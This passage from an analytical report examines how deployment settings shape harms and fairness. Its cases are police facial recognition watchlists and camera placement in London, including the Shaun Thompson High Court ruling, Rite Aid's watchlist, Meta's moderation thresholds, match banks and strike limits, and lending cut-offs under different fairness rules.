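The choice of list and location also affects who is falsely flagged. False matches are mostly between people of the same sex and ethnicity, so the first formula applies roughly within each group. The number of Black people falsely flagged depends on how many Black people pass the camera, how many are on the list, and how often the software mistakes one for another.

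The National Physical Laboratory measured a similar effect in its Cognitec test. The searches had counted each group equally, so the laboratory reweighted them to match the 2021 census of England and Wales and, separately, police arrest figures. The table shows each group's share of the top-ranked photographs in searches that should have returned nobody.

| Searches and threshold | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
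|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, no threshold | 17% | 19% | 20% | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| Census mix, no threshold | 11% | 12% | 5% | 5% | 36% | 30% |
| Arrest mix, no threshold | 4% | 19% | 4% | 10% | 16% | 47% |
| Equal groups, threshold 0.70 | 20% | 19% | 37% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Census mix, threshold 0.70 | 17% | 15% | 15% | 5% | 33% | 16% |
| Arrest mix, threshold 0.70 | 4% | 27% | 9% | 16% | 14% | 29% |

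With the same model and a threshold of 0.70, switching from equal groups to the arrest mix cuts Black women's share of false results from 37% to 9%. The mix can therefore matter more than the algorithm's bias, as the laboratory concluded. But the bias remains, since Black women make up about 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false results, while white men make up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false results. A deployer who looked only at the last row might see that white men have the largest share and miss the bias against Black women.

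With live cameras, the people at risk are passers-by. Suppose a watchlist has 6,000 Black faces and 3,000 white ones, and the software is equally accurate for both. A Black passer-by is still about twice as likely as a white one to set off a false alert, because the list has twice as many people to confuse them with. Moving the camera to a street where more Black people walk increases the number affected. An unbiased model can therefore produce very unequal results, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

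### Cameras in Black neighbourhoods

The Met's cameras falsely flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, eight of them Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Officers did not stop four of the ten, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

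Eight out of ten is a lopsided result, even for such a small sample. If four in ten passers-by had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk, eight or more of the ten false alerts would have gone to Black people only about 1% of the time. If half had been Black, the figure would have been about 5%. The Met's answer is convincing only if close to half of the people its cameras scanned were Black, or if Black people were heavily represented on its watchlists. Either would be a reason to examine its settings more closely. The force could help settle this by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and estimates of the make-up of the crowds it scanned.

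A wider complaint is that the cameras go to Black neighbourhoods in the first place. London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) presents a Green Party member's report that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. The Met says that it sends the cameras where crime is higher. In its evidence to the High Court, it denied choosing places for their crowds and gave examples of busy areas that do not qualify as hotspots, including Knightsbridge and Tower Bridge. (The 2026 log does list a deployment in Knightsbridge, as a crime hotspot.)

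The log contains some evidence for both sides. The Met ran seven deployments in Harlesden and Catford, which have large Black populations. They produced about one correct alert per 850 faces, nearly twice the London average, which fits the claim that the Met puts cameras where wanted people are. But they also produced four of the year's 17 false alerts from only 43,000 faces, while five deployments on Tottenham Court Road produced no false alerts from 200,000 faces. Picking out places after seeing the results exaggerates such contrasts, and the log does not record anyone's ethnicity, so this is only a reason to investigate.

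High success rates can't fully justify the choice of places either, because the watchlists come from police records, and officers tend to record more suspects in areas where they spend more time. Cameras in those areas will then find more people on the watchlists. The force could compare its hotspot map with sources that depend less on police activity, such as hospital records of assaults.

Camera placement also burdens people who never trigger a false alert. The Met sent its cameras to North End in Croydon about 30 times between January and mid-October 2026, and to Richmond station twice. Someone who shops in Croydon has their face scanned far more often, whoever they are. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that fixed cameras in Croydon led to more than 170 arrests over six months and that local crime fell by 10.5%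 from the same period a year before. The arrests are a benefit, but the fall in crime is harder to attribute to the cameras without a comparison with similar areas that had none.

### Shaun Thompson and the High Court

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station. Thompson, a Black Londoner, volunteers with a group that patrols the streets to keep young people out of violence. The software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest. His brother had allegedly breached bail in a case about serious violence against Thompson.

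The officers doubted that they had the right man. They questioned him anyway, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He showed them a picture of his passport on his phone, and they let him go after checking police records about his brother.

The model contributed to the harm by giving two brothers a high similarity score. The deployer had set the threshold at 0.6, lower than the current 0.64, but Thompson's score is not public, and he might have triggered an alert at 0.64 too. Listing the brother was reasonable. The worst of the harm came after the alert, when officers continued despite their doubts.

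Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. The force rewrote its policy in September 2024 and later paid Thompson to settle the original claim, so the trial was about the new policy. The claimants argued that it left officers too much freedom over where to put cameras, which would breach the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly.

In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, because the force's rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where facial recognition cameras could go. One watchlist category covered anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence.

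Holgate and Farbey dismissed the new claim on 21 April 2026. They found the policy clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, for three connected reasons. First, some people can go on a hotspot list only if their suspected offences match the types common at that hotspot, which links the list to the place. Second, they read the rules on purpose, list and location as working together, so meeting only one is not enough. Third, an authorising officer must refuse any deployment whose benefits do not justify its effect on people's rights.

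The claimants also presented estimates by a mathematician, Martin Utley, that the policy allowed cameras in 85% of the Met's area, or 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The Met defines a crime hotspot as an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local command. The Met estimated that the usable parts of hotspots made up 7.6% of London, after excluding rivers, private land and other unsuitable places. The judges found the dispute irrelevant because, in their view, the share of a city that a rule covers does not determine whether the rule is clear or arbitrary.

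That is sound as a matter of law, but because the definition compares each area with others under the same local command, even the safest parts of London will have hotspots. The definition therefore does little to stop the cameras from spreading, and the authorising officer has to provide most of the restraint.

The link between list and place may also be weaker in practice than on paper. The judges accepted that three categories have no connection with the location: people suspected of serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and high-risk offenders under joint supervision. When the Met runs two deployments on the same day, the lists usually differ in length by no more than about 50 names. On 14 May 2026, the Brixton list had 17,585 people and the Kingston list had 17,594. Lists of similar length can contain different people, but these figures suggest that most of each list covers the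 whole of London.

Each name added to a watchlist increases the risk of a false alert, so the judges were slightly wrong on the arithmetic when they held that, once a list can locate some people, adding others makes no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by. The increase is tiny at the Met's current threshold, but a force with a lower threshold or worse pictures could not assume it would be so small.

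The court did not decide whether live face recognition is effective or whether any particular deployment was justified, and it did not rule on permanent cameras like those in Croydon. It accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could be unlawful, but the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" that this one was. A claimant with better evidence could therefore still bring a challenge over deployments in Black neighbourhoods.

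### Rite Aid's watchlist

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, examined how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's watchlist worked in practice. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. The FTC announced a settlement with the company in December 2023.

According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid built a list of tens of thousands of pictures for its facial recognition system, many of them low quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. Because of one false match, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

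The choice of shops made this worse for some groups. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group. The complaint also alleged that false matches were more likely in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot, in a limited number of shops, that it had ended more than three years earlier. Under the settlement, it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

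The FTC accused Rite Aid of failing to test its facial recognition system's accuracy before using it, so the complaint doesn't establish how good the model was. A blurred picture taken from above gives even a very good model little information about a face. Such a picture can keep matching strangers for as long as it stays on the watchlist, and Rite Aid's system did flag the same listed person in dozens of shops across the country. A deployer can catch this by counting the alerts for each picture. If one picture keeps matching different people, staff should replace or remove it.

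## Setting removal thresholds and match lists in content moderation

Social media companies also set thresholds and keep lists of things to look for, but their systems often act before a person reviews the result. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented example because it publishes figures on its mistakes and answers questions from the Oversight Board, which it set up to hear appeals against its decisions. Meta builds many of its own moderation models, so it is often both developer and deployer.

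### From a score to a strike

When someone posts a comment, picture or video, a model called a classifier scores how likely it is to break a particular rule. If the score reaches the threshold, the system can automatically remove the post, cover it with a warning screen or show it to fewer people. Other posts may wait for a human reviewer, along with posts that users have reported. Software sets the order in which reviewers see them. The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024) describes reports that Meta closed because the software had not put them forward for review within 48 hours.

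Match banks are a separate route to removal. A match bank stores images and videos that reviewers have already judged, and the system automatically applies the same decision to copies.

A removal can put a strike on the user's account, and enough strikes lead to restrictions or suspension. The user can appeal to Meta and, if that fails, to the Oversight Board. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not.

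### Lowering the threshold in October 2023

Meta normally hid an Instagram comment as hostile only if its classifier gave at least an 80% chance that the comment broke the rules. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta cut that threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, the change had the desired effect in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. Meta then lowered the threshold to 25% only in those territories.

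The Wall Street Journal revealed the change in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), and the US senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the article's figures in a letter to Meta that December. A Meta spokesperson told the newspaper that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere. Muslim employees objected on an internal forum. One wrote that Meta's words and actions seemed "completely opposed", since it had promised to apply its policies equally around the world.

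The employees wanted Meta to treat the same comment the same way wherever it came from, while Meta was trying to leave similar amounts of abuse visible in each place. A company usually can't achieve both kinds of equality if abuse is more common in one place than another.

Meta's treatment of Hebrew makes its position harder to defend. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* quotes the Journal's finding that Meta had not been using its Hebrew classifier for hostile speech on Instagram comments because the company lacked the data to make the classifier work properly. That is a sensible reason to leave a classifier off, but Meta made its Arabic system more aggressive even though its Arabic tools also had trouble with the Palestinian dialect.

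The Oversight Board later found that Meta had also lowered its thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, under its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. Meta called the measures temporary, but it still hadn't restored the old thresholds on 11 December 2023, more than two months after the attack, according to the Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not that it justifies erring towards removing footage that draws attention to possible war crimes.

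### What the change implied about costs

If the scores were calibrated, the thresholds show how Meta weighed its errors. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 80% is right when wrongly hiding a comment does four times as much harm as missing a hostile one, and a threshold of 25% is right when it does a third as much. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 25% therefore reduced the relative weight of wrongly hiding a comment twelvefold. The first cut, to 40%, reduced it sixfold, and the second cut halved it again.

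If the classifier were calibrated, at most one in five comments hidden at a threshold of 80% would be harmless. But among the comments that Meta hid only because it lowered the threshold from 40% to 25%, between 60% and 75% would be harmless.

Hiding a comment moves it to the bottom of the list, where readers can still click to see it. This penalty is fairly mild, but it was just as mild when the threshold was 80%, so its mildness can't explain the change. Meta could argue that hostile comments had become more dangerous because people were being killed. That would justify a lower threshold, but not obviously one twelve times as tolerant of mistakes, or one that applied only to Palestinians.

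Meta's stated reason, that more comments broke the rules, doesn't justify a lower threshold if the scores are calibrated. A calibrated score already reflects the base rate, so when more comments break the rules, more of them score above 80%.

A better argument for what Meta did is that a classifier calibrated in peacetime gives scores that are too low when abuse suddenly becomes more common. Suppose 1% of comments broke the rules before the attack and 10% did afterwards. Elkan's correction for a change in base rate then multiplies the odds behind each score by 11, so a comment that scored 27% would have had about an 80% chance of breaking the rules. With these made-up but plausible figures, a threshold of 25% would have been close to the old standard.

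But the correction assumes that harmless comments looked the same as before, and they had probably changed a lot because many more people were posting about Gaza. The Intercept saw hidden comments containing only three Palestinian flags, or only hashtags such as #Gaza and #ceasefirenow. Meta replied that it had no special policy on the flag and hid it only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules.

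Dialect is another reason for doubt, because an independent audit commissioned by Meta had already concluded in 2022 that the company's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. A classifier that can't distinguish hostile comments from harmless ones in a dialect may give both middling scores, and lowering the threshold then hides many more of both. So a score of 25% might not mean the same in Palestinian Arabic as in Egyptian Arabic. Meta could have checked by asking Palestinian Arabic speakers to judge a few hundred comments from each range of scores, without showing them the scores.

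The best-known collection of complaints, Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), provides limited evidence about the thresholds. It documents 1,050 cases of suppressed posts and accounts, of which 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine. The researchers had asked the public for examples from any viewpoint, so the cases were not a random sample. Most of the posts were in English, and they came from more than 60 countries, so a threshold that applied only in the Palestinian territories can't explain most of them. Human Rights Watch also blamed Meta's broad rules on praising banned organisations, its inconsistent exceptions for newsworthy posts and its apparent deference to government requests.

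### Raising the threshold in 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down, and admitted that this meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff". For less serious violations, Meta would rely more on users' reports.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more information and raised thresholds. In some cases it also required several layers of review before a removal. Extra layers work much like a higher threshold. If each reviewer confirms 90% of real violations and wrongly confirms 20% of harmless posts, two independent reviewers who must agree will remove 81% of the violations and 4% of the harmless posts.

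It makes sense to treat serious and minor violations differently, since missing a post that sells drugs does more harm than missing an insult. Meta also kept automatically hiding bullying from teenagers, which is reasonable if bullying hurts them more than it hurts adults.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding those made against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the reduction at more than 75%.

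These are large reductions, but a company can make fewer mistakes just by removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and action on bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. If 15% of the hateful-conduct removals were wrong in both quarters, mistakes would have fallen by 54%, from 1.11 million to 510,000, with no improvement in accuracy.

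Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure because it doesn't improve automatically when removals fall. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. The latest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026. Instagram's share of wrong removals fell from about 13% to 8% in under a year, while Facebook's barely changed.

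The improvement since December 2024 looks smaller on this measure. If the share of removals that were wrong fell from 15% to 10%, better accuracy alone would have cut mistakes by a third. Cutting them by 75% would also require about 62% fewer removals. The US may have improved more than the rest of the world, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that much of Meta's reduction in mistakes came from removing less content.

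The remaining mistakes still affect many people. According to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or over half a million a day in total. Meta emphasizes that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but most posts were never at risk of removal. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives at the end of 2025.

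Meta assesses the precision of its own enforcement. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check samples of removed content against the company's rules, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. The measure covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions. A worldwide average can also hide much worse results in a particular language, which is where the problems of October 2023 arose.

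### What happened to harmful content

To gauge how much it missed, which precision doesn't measure, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. Meta says prevalence has stayed much the same for most kinds of violation since January 2025. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
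|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

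The figure tripled in about 18 months, from roughly one view in 1,500 to one in 500. Some of the increase is due to the change in labelling, and wars produce violent footage whatever the threshold. But Meta said its efforts to reduce mistakes had also raised prevalence in the second quarter of 2025, and that it had then taken steps to limit the increase. So the trade-off Zuckerberg described was real, although the published figures don't show how large it was.

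By contrast, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to using large language models to find posts that its older systems missed.

*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025. This count and Meta's prevalence figures can both be right, because Meta counts only what its rules forbid, and it loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025. Comments that the new rules allow no longer count as harmful. The looser rules would also have reduced removals, so the fall in hateful-conduct removals isn't all due to thresholds.

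### One wrong entry in a match bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest, redrawn to show three officers beating someone on the ground. Meta automatically removed the cartoon sixteen months later, when it had three views and no user reports.

The cartoon matched an image in a bank of content about criminal organisations, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Meta's software turns each banked image into a string of data called a hash and looks for posts with a matching hash. Meta can set a bank to remove matches, cover them with a warning or leave them alone. It can also set a bank to check only new uploads or old posts too, and this one evidently checked old posts.

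The software correctly matched the user's picture to the cartoon in the bank, but a reviewer had added that cartoon by mistake. Meta required two reviewers to agree before adding anything to this kind of bank, and evidently that didn't prevent the error.

Meta removed the cartoon from many accounts, and 215 users appealed. Reviewers agreed with 210 of them, or 98%, yet the image stayed in the bank and the removals continued. Meta rejected the appeal from the user whose case later reached the Board, saying the cartoon incited violence. After the Board took the case, Meta admitted that both the removal and the rejection of the appeal were wrong.

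The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but a month later nobody had taken the cartoon off the match list. Meta eventually restored the other copies and cancelled the strikes. It didn't let the Board publish the total number of removals, so the number of people affected is not public.

A wrong entry in a bank affects everyone who posts the same picture, while a wrong decision about an ordinary post affects one user. Banks are useful because a correct entry also applies to every copy. Checking an entry takes the same effort whether the picture has three copies or three million, so Meta should spend more time checking the entries that produce the most removals.

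### How a bank can correct itself

A platform needs very few appeals to spot an entry as bad as the cartoon. Suppose one bank entry in 100 is wrong, and appeals succeed 98% of the time against wrong entries and 10% of the time against correct ones. If reviewers decide each appeal independently and the first three against an entry all succeed, the entry has about a 90% chance of being wrong. If the first five all succeed, the chance is about 99.9%. By that standard, Meta had enough evidence more than 200 appeals before it acted.

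Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, which includes its response to the Board, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" based on this idea. It pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a large enough share of all appeals, so that reviewers can look at the entry again. Meta expected more of the teams that run its banks to adopt the feature. Meta was also testing a tool to look for patterns in appeals, and for some established banks it already removed heavily appealed entries within 48 hours. When reviewers find a picture harmless, they can move it to an "ignore" bank, which protects copies from removal.

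Pausing the entry first matters most, because removals continue while an alert waits in a queue. The people who check a paused entry should not see the earlier verdict. Meta's banks can include guidance for reviewers looking at a banked picture, which could lead them to repeat the original mistake. If they find an error, Meta should restore every copy and cancel the strikes without waiting for users to appeal.

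Appeals can't catch every wrong entry, because many people never appeal and some entries affect only a few users, so a deployer also needs to check a random sample of entries. The Board asked Meta to publish the error rate of its banks for each policy. Meta refused, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system would be misleading because a later step may correct an earlier error. But in the cartoon's case, the later steps corrected individual removals without fixing their cause. A worldwide precision of 91% would not show that a particular bank entry was wrong every time.

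Banks can also extend good decisions to other posts. In November 2023, Meta's systems removed a video of dead and injured people, including children, near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. After the Board took up the case, Meta restored the video with a warning screen and added a copy to a bank so that identical videos would stay up with the same warning.

### How many strikes

The strike limit determines how many times a user can break the rules before losing the account. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that Meta would suspend an account involved in sex trafficking "upon the 17th violation", a limit she called very high by any measure in the industry, according to Roth's report on the deposition for The Verge. Her testimony is one former employee's account, made public in November 2025 in a court filing by plaintiffs suing Meta, who include school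 districts, children and parents (Independent on Saturday, *Unsealed court documents show Meta turned a blind eye to sex trafficking*, 2025).

The best reason for allowing several strikes is that some will be wrong. Suppose someone posts 1,000 harmless things a year, Meta wrongly removes one post in a thousand, and each removal adds a strike that lasts all year. With a limit of one strike, 63% of such users would lose their accounts within the year. With a limit of three, 8% would, and with five, 0.4%. Raising the limit from five to 17 would therefore protect almost no additional innocent users.

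A limit of 17 strikes protects people who break the rules. If Meta catches half of a trafficker's posts, the account will last for about 34 posts on average, compared with ten under a limit of five. Even five is hard to defend for a crime this serious. Having a person review the account after the first strike would protect innocent users much better than allowing everyone another 16.

Mistakes tend to fall on certain users, although the example assumes they are spread evenly. If Meta wrongly removed one in a hundred posts by someone documenting a war, and that person posted 1,000 times a year, they would have a 97% chance of being suspended under a limit of five. Meta partly addressed this in October 2023 by ending strikes for automatic removals based on match banks. The Oversight Board thought this helped, but pointed out that it did not keep the posts themselves online.

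For minor offences, Meta also lets users clear their first strike by completing a short course on the rules. Users cleared more than two million strikes this way over three months in early 2025. Nearly half of those who answered a survey question said they hadn't known the rule they broke, so an explanation was probably more useful to many of them than a penalty.

### Appeals without a human reviewer

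When the user who posted the Al-Shifa video appealed, Meta's system automatically rejected the appeal because its classifiers had given the video a high score. Nobody at Meta looked at the video until the Oversight Board chose the case. Meta then concluded that it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs, which its rules banned, and that the video should have stayed up with a warning even if it did.

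The Board suggested that the lower threshold may have made this mistake more likely. But if the score was high enough to reject the appeal, it may have been above the old threshold too. Not sending the appeal to a person probably mattered more, because a model that decides both the removal and the appeal will usually repeat its mistakes. In the formula for expected harm, the share of false alarms that review stops would then be close to zero.

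A high score is also weaker evidence on appeal than in the original decision. Even if 95% of posts with a given score break the rules, the share may be much lower among appealed posts, because people who believe they did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal. A deployer can't rely on the original calibration to decide appeals without testing it on appealed posts.

Automatic closing doesn't always produce the wrong answer. Three Facebook posts from November 2023 used the phrase "From the River to the Sea", and the users who reported them appealed when Meta left them up. Meta closed all the appeals without human review. The Board agreed that none of the posts broke the rules, although its members disagreed about how Meta should treat the phrase in general. One of the posts had about 8 million views and 937 people had reported it, so a person should have looked at the appeals even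 if the answer was likely to be the same. (Human reviewers had looked at some of the earlier reports.)

Human Rights Watch documented more than 300 cases in which users couldn't appeal because the appeal system didn't work. Meta told the organisation that it might not be able to review everything during a conflict, and that users outside the EU couldn't appeal when it made their posts less visible. These gaps also hide mistakes from Meta, because it can't use appeals to correct a match bank if users can't make them. Meta reported that appeals and restored content both fell in early 2025, which could mean that it was making fewer mistakes or that appeals had become harder to make or win.

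Meta is now handing more of this work to AI. In June 2026, it said that AI did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). The following month, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. Employees later told the Guardian that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and that mistakes had become harder to correct (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

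Meta replied that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more violations. If so, using them for first decisions is reasonable. The employees could still be right about particular languages, since an average doesn't show how the systems perform in each one. Even a better model needs someone to check its mistakes. Meta could keep human reviewers for account suspensions and for languages the model handles badly, and have them recheck a random sample of the appeals it closes automatically.

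## Setting cut-offs and exclusion rules in lending

A lending model predicts how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender refuses anyone whose score falls below its cut-off. A wrong refusal denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it. But a wrong approval can also hurt the applicant by leaving a default on their record, so a lower cut-off isn't always better for applicants.

### From a score to a loan

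The US student lender Earnest Operations settled a case with Massachusetts in 2025. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the state Attorney General's Office describes how the company handled applications. Two early screening stages included exclusion rules, which were fixed conditions that applicants had to meet whatever their score. A third stage produced a risk score. Earnest's models recommended whether to approve a loan and at what interest rate, with better rates for higher scores. Until 2018, underwriters, the staff who assess applications, could in practice overrule both recommendations.

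A lender's deployment settings therefore include its prices, its exclusion rules and the discretion it gives staff, as well as its cut-off.

### Two break-even points

Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $400 on a default. If p is the chance of repayment, the lender makes money on average when

100p > 400(1 − p), which means p > 80%.

The borrower has a different break-even point. In an early analysis of how cut-offs affect the people they are meant to help, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150. The average borrower then gains when

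75p > 150(1 − p), which means p > 67%.

| Chance of repayment | Lender's average result per loan | Borrower's average change in credit score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +$50 | +53 points |
| 80% | $0 | +30 points |
| 75% | −$25 | +19 points |
| 67% | −$67 | 0 points |
| 60% | −$100 | −15 points |

A lender that maximises profit refuses everyone whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%, although a loan would raise their credit scores on average. If it lowers the cut-off to 60%, it also lends to people with a 60% to 67% chance of repaying, whose scores fall on average because up to four in ten of them default.

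The size of the gap depends on the lender's costs. If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the lender needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it refuses many more people who would benefit. The lender can narrow the gap by charging borrowers more. Earning $200 on each repaid loan would lower its break-even point to 67%, but the higher repayments could push some borrowers into default.

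Liu and colleagues applied these figures to 2003 credit scores for black and white Americans. They compared a bank that maximised profit with one that had to approve the same share of each group. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the black group's average score. White people made up 82% of the simulated population, so the bank lost less by approving more black applicants, including many who were likely to default, than by turning away profitable white ones. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent to fewer people in both groups, and equal approval rates did not lower the black group's average.

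A group's average falls only when the losses of borrowers below 67% outweigh the gains of those above it. A looser cut-off can therefore raise a group's average while leaving some of its members worse off.

The result also depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption that refusal leaves applicants' scores unchanged on average. If being refused did as much harm as losing 15 points, perhaps because the applicant then turned to a more expensive lender, borrowing would be better for anyone with more than a 60% chance of repaying. The 75 and 150 points are assumptions too, and a credit score is a narrow measure of someone's welfare. So the analysis doesn't show that equal approval rates generally do harm, but it is a good reason to check how likely the extra borrowers are to repay.

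The paper also suggests a more direct policy, which is to decide how much profit the lender should give up and then use it to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible. In the example, the lender would start with applicants just below 80% and never go below 67%.

### One set of scores, five policies

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had already used the same 2003 data, with 301,536 scores, to work out what different fairness rules would cost a lender. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at standard rates, 82% of people did not default. Hardt et al. assumed that the lender broke even at that score, which makes a wrong approval about 4.6 times as costly as a wrong refusal.

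| Policy | Who gets loans | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit, with a separate cut-off for each group | Black people who would repay are much less likely to qualify than others who would | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | Much the same as under maximum profit | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of each group's reliable payers qualifies | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | The same share of reliable payers qualifies in each group, and the same share of defaulters | 80.2% |
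| Equal approval rates | The same share of each group qualifies, and black people who would repay now have the advantage | 69.8% |

Ignoring race cost the lender less than 1% of its profit but did little for black applicants who would have repaid. Equalizing approval rates across racial groups among applicants who would repay (equal opportunity) cost 7%, and equalizing them among all applicants cost 30%.

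Equalised odds is expensive because the lender has to classify everyone as badly as it classifies the group whose behaviour the scores predict worst. It also has to set two cut-offs for each group and decide by chance, with a set probability, whether people who score between them qualify.

Equal opportunity looks like the best compromise, since it also avoided lowering the black group's average score in the simulations by Liu and colleagues. But they proved that equal opportunity can lead a lender to approve fewer people from a disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising lender would, if repayment prospects within that group are very unequal.

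American lenders could hardly adopt equal opportunity as it stands, because separate cut-offs by race would invite a discrimination claim. They can still use it to check whether a single cut-off refuses reliable payers from one group more often than those from another. The exact percentages are less useful now, because the scores are more than 20 years old and defaulting on any account was much more common than defaulting on a particular new loan. The paper's estimate of the new-loan risk at a score of 620 is about 2%.

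### Fairness after the cut-off moves

Most fairness measures change with the cut-off, as they did in the face-recognition tests. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that a lender's cut-off may depend on how much risk it will accept, its products, market conditions or its supervisor's demands. A lender that passes a fairness test with a cut-off of 80% and then tightens it to 85% in a recession needs to repeat the test.

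Even when two groups have equal approval rates, refused applicants in one group can also find it harder to qualify later. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in each group. In one group, most of those refused could qualify by paying off a credit card, while in the other most would need several more years of credit history. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) proposes measuring this difference by finding the set of changes that would get each refused applicant approved with the least effort. A lender could use the results to tell applicants what to work on, or to identify a group whose refused members would need years to meet its cut-off.

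Higher profits on loans to one group can also be a sign of unfair treatment, because the lender may be holding that group to a stricter standard or charging it too much. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) compared a lender's profits on loans to different groups and found gaps that differences in how people shopped around did not explain. Comparing borrowers close to the cut-off would be the clearest test for a stricter standard, because a group with many very safe borrowers can have a higher average profit even when everyone faces the same cut-off.

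### Looking for a less discriminatory model

American lenders can't easily set cut-offs by race, so they look for a different model that predicts almost as well and produces smaller gaps between groups. This changes the model rather than a deployment setting, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, which is a policy choice much like setting a cut-off.

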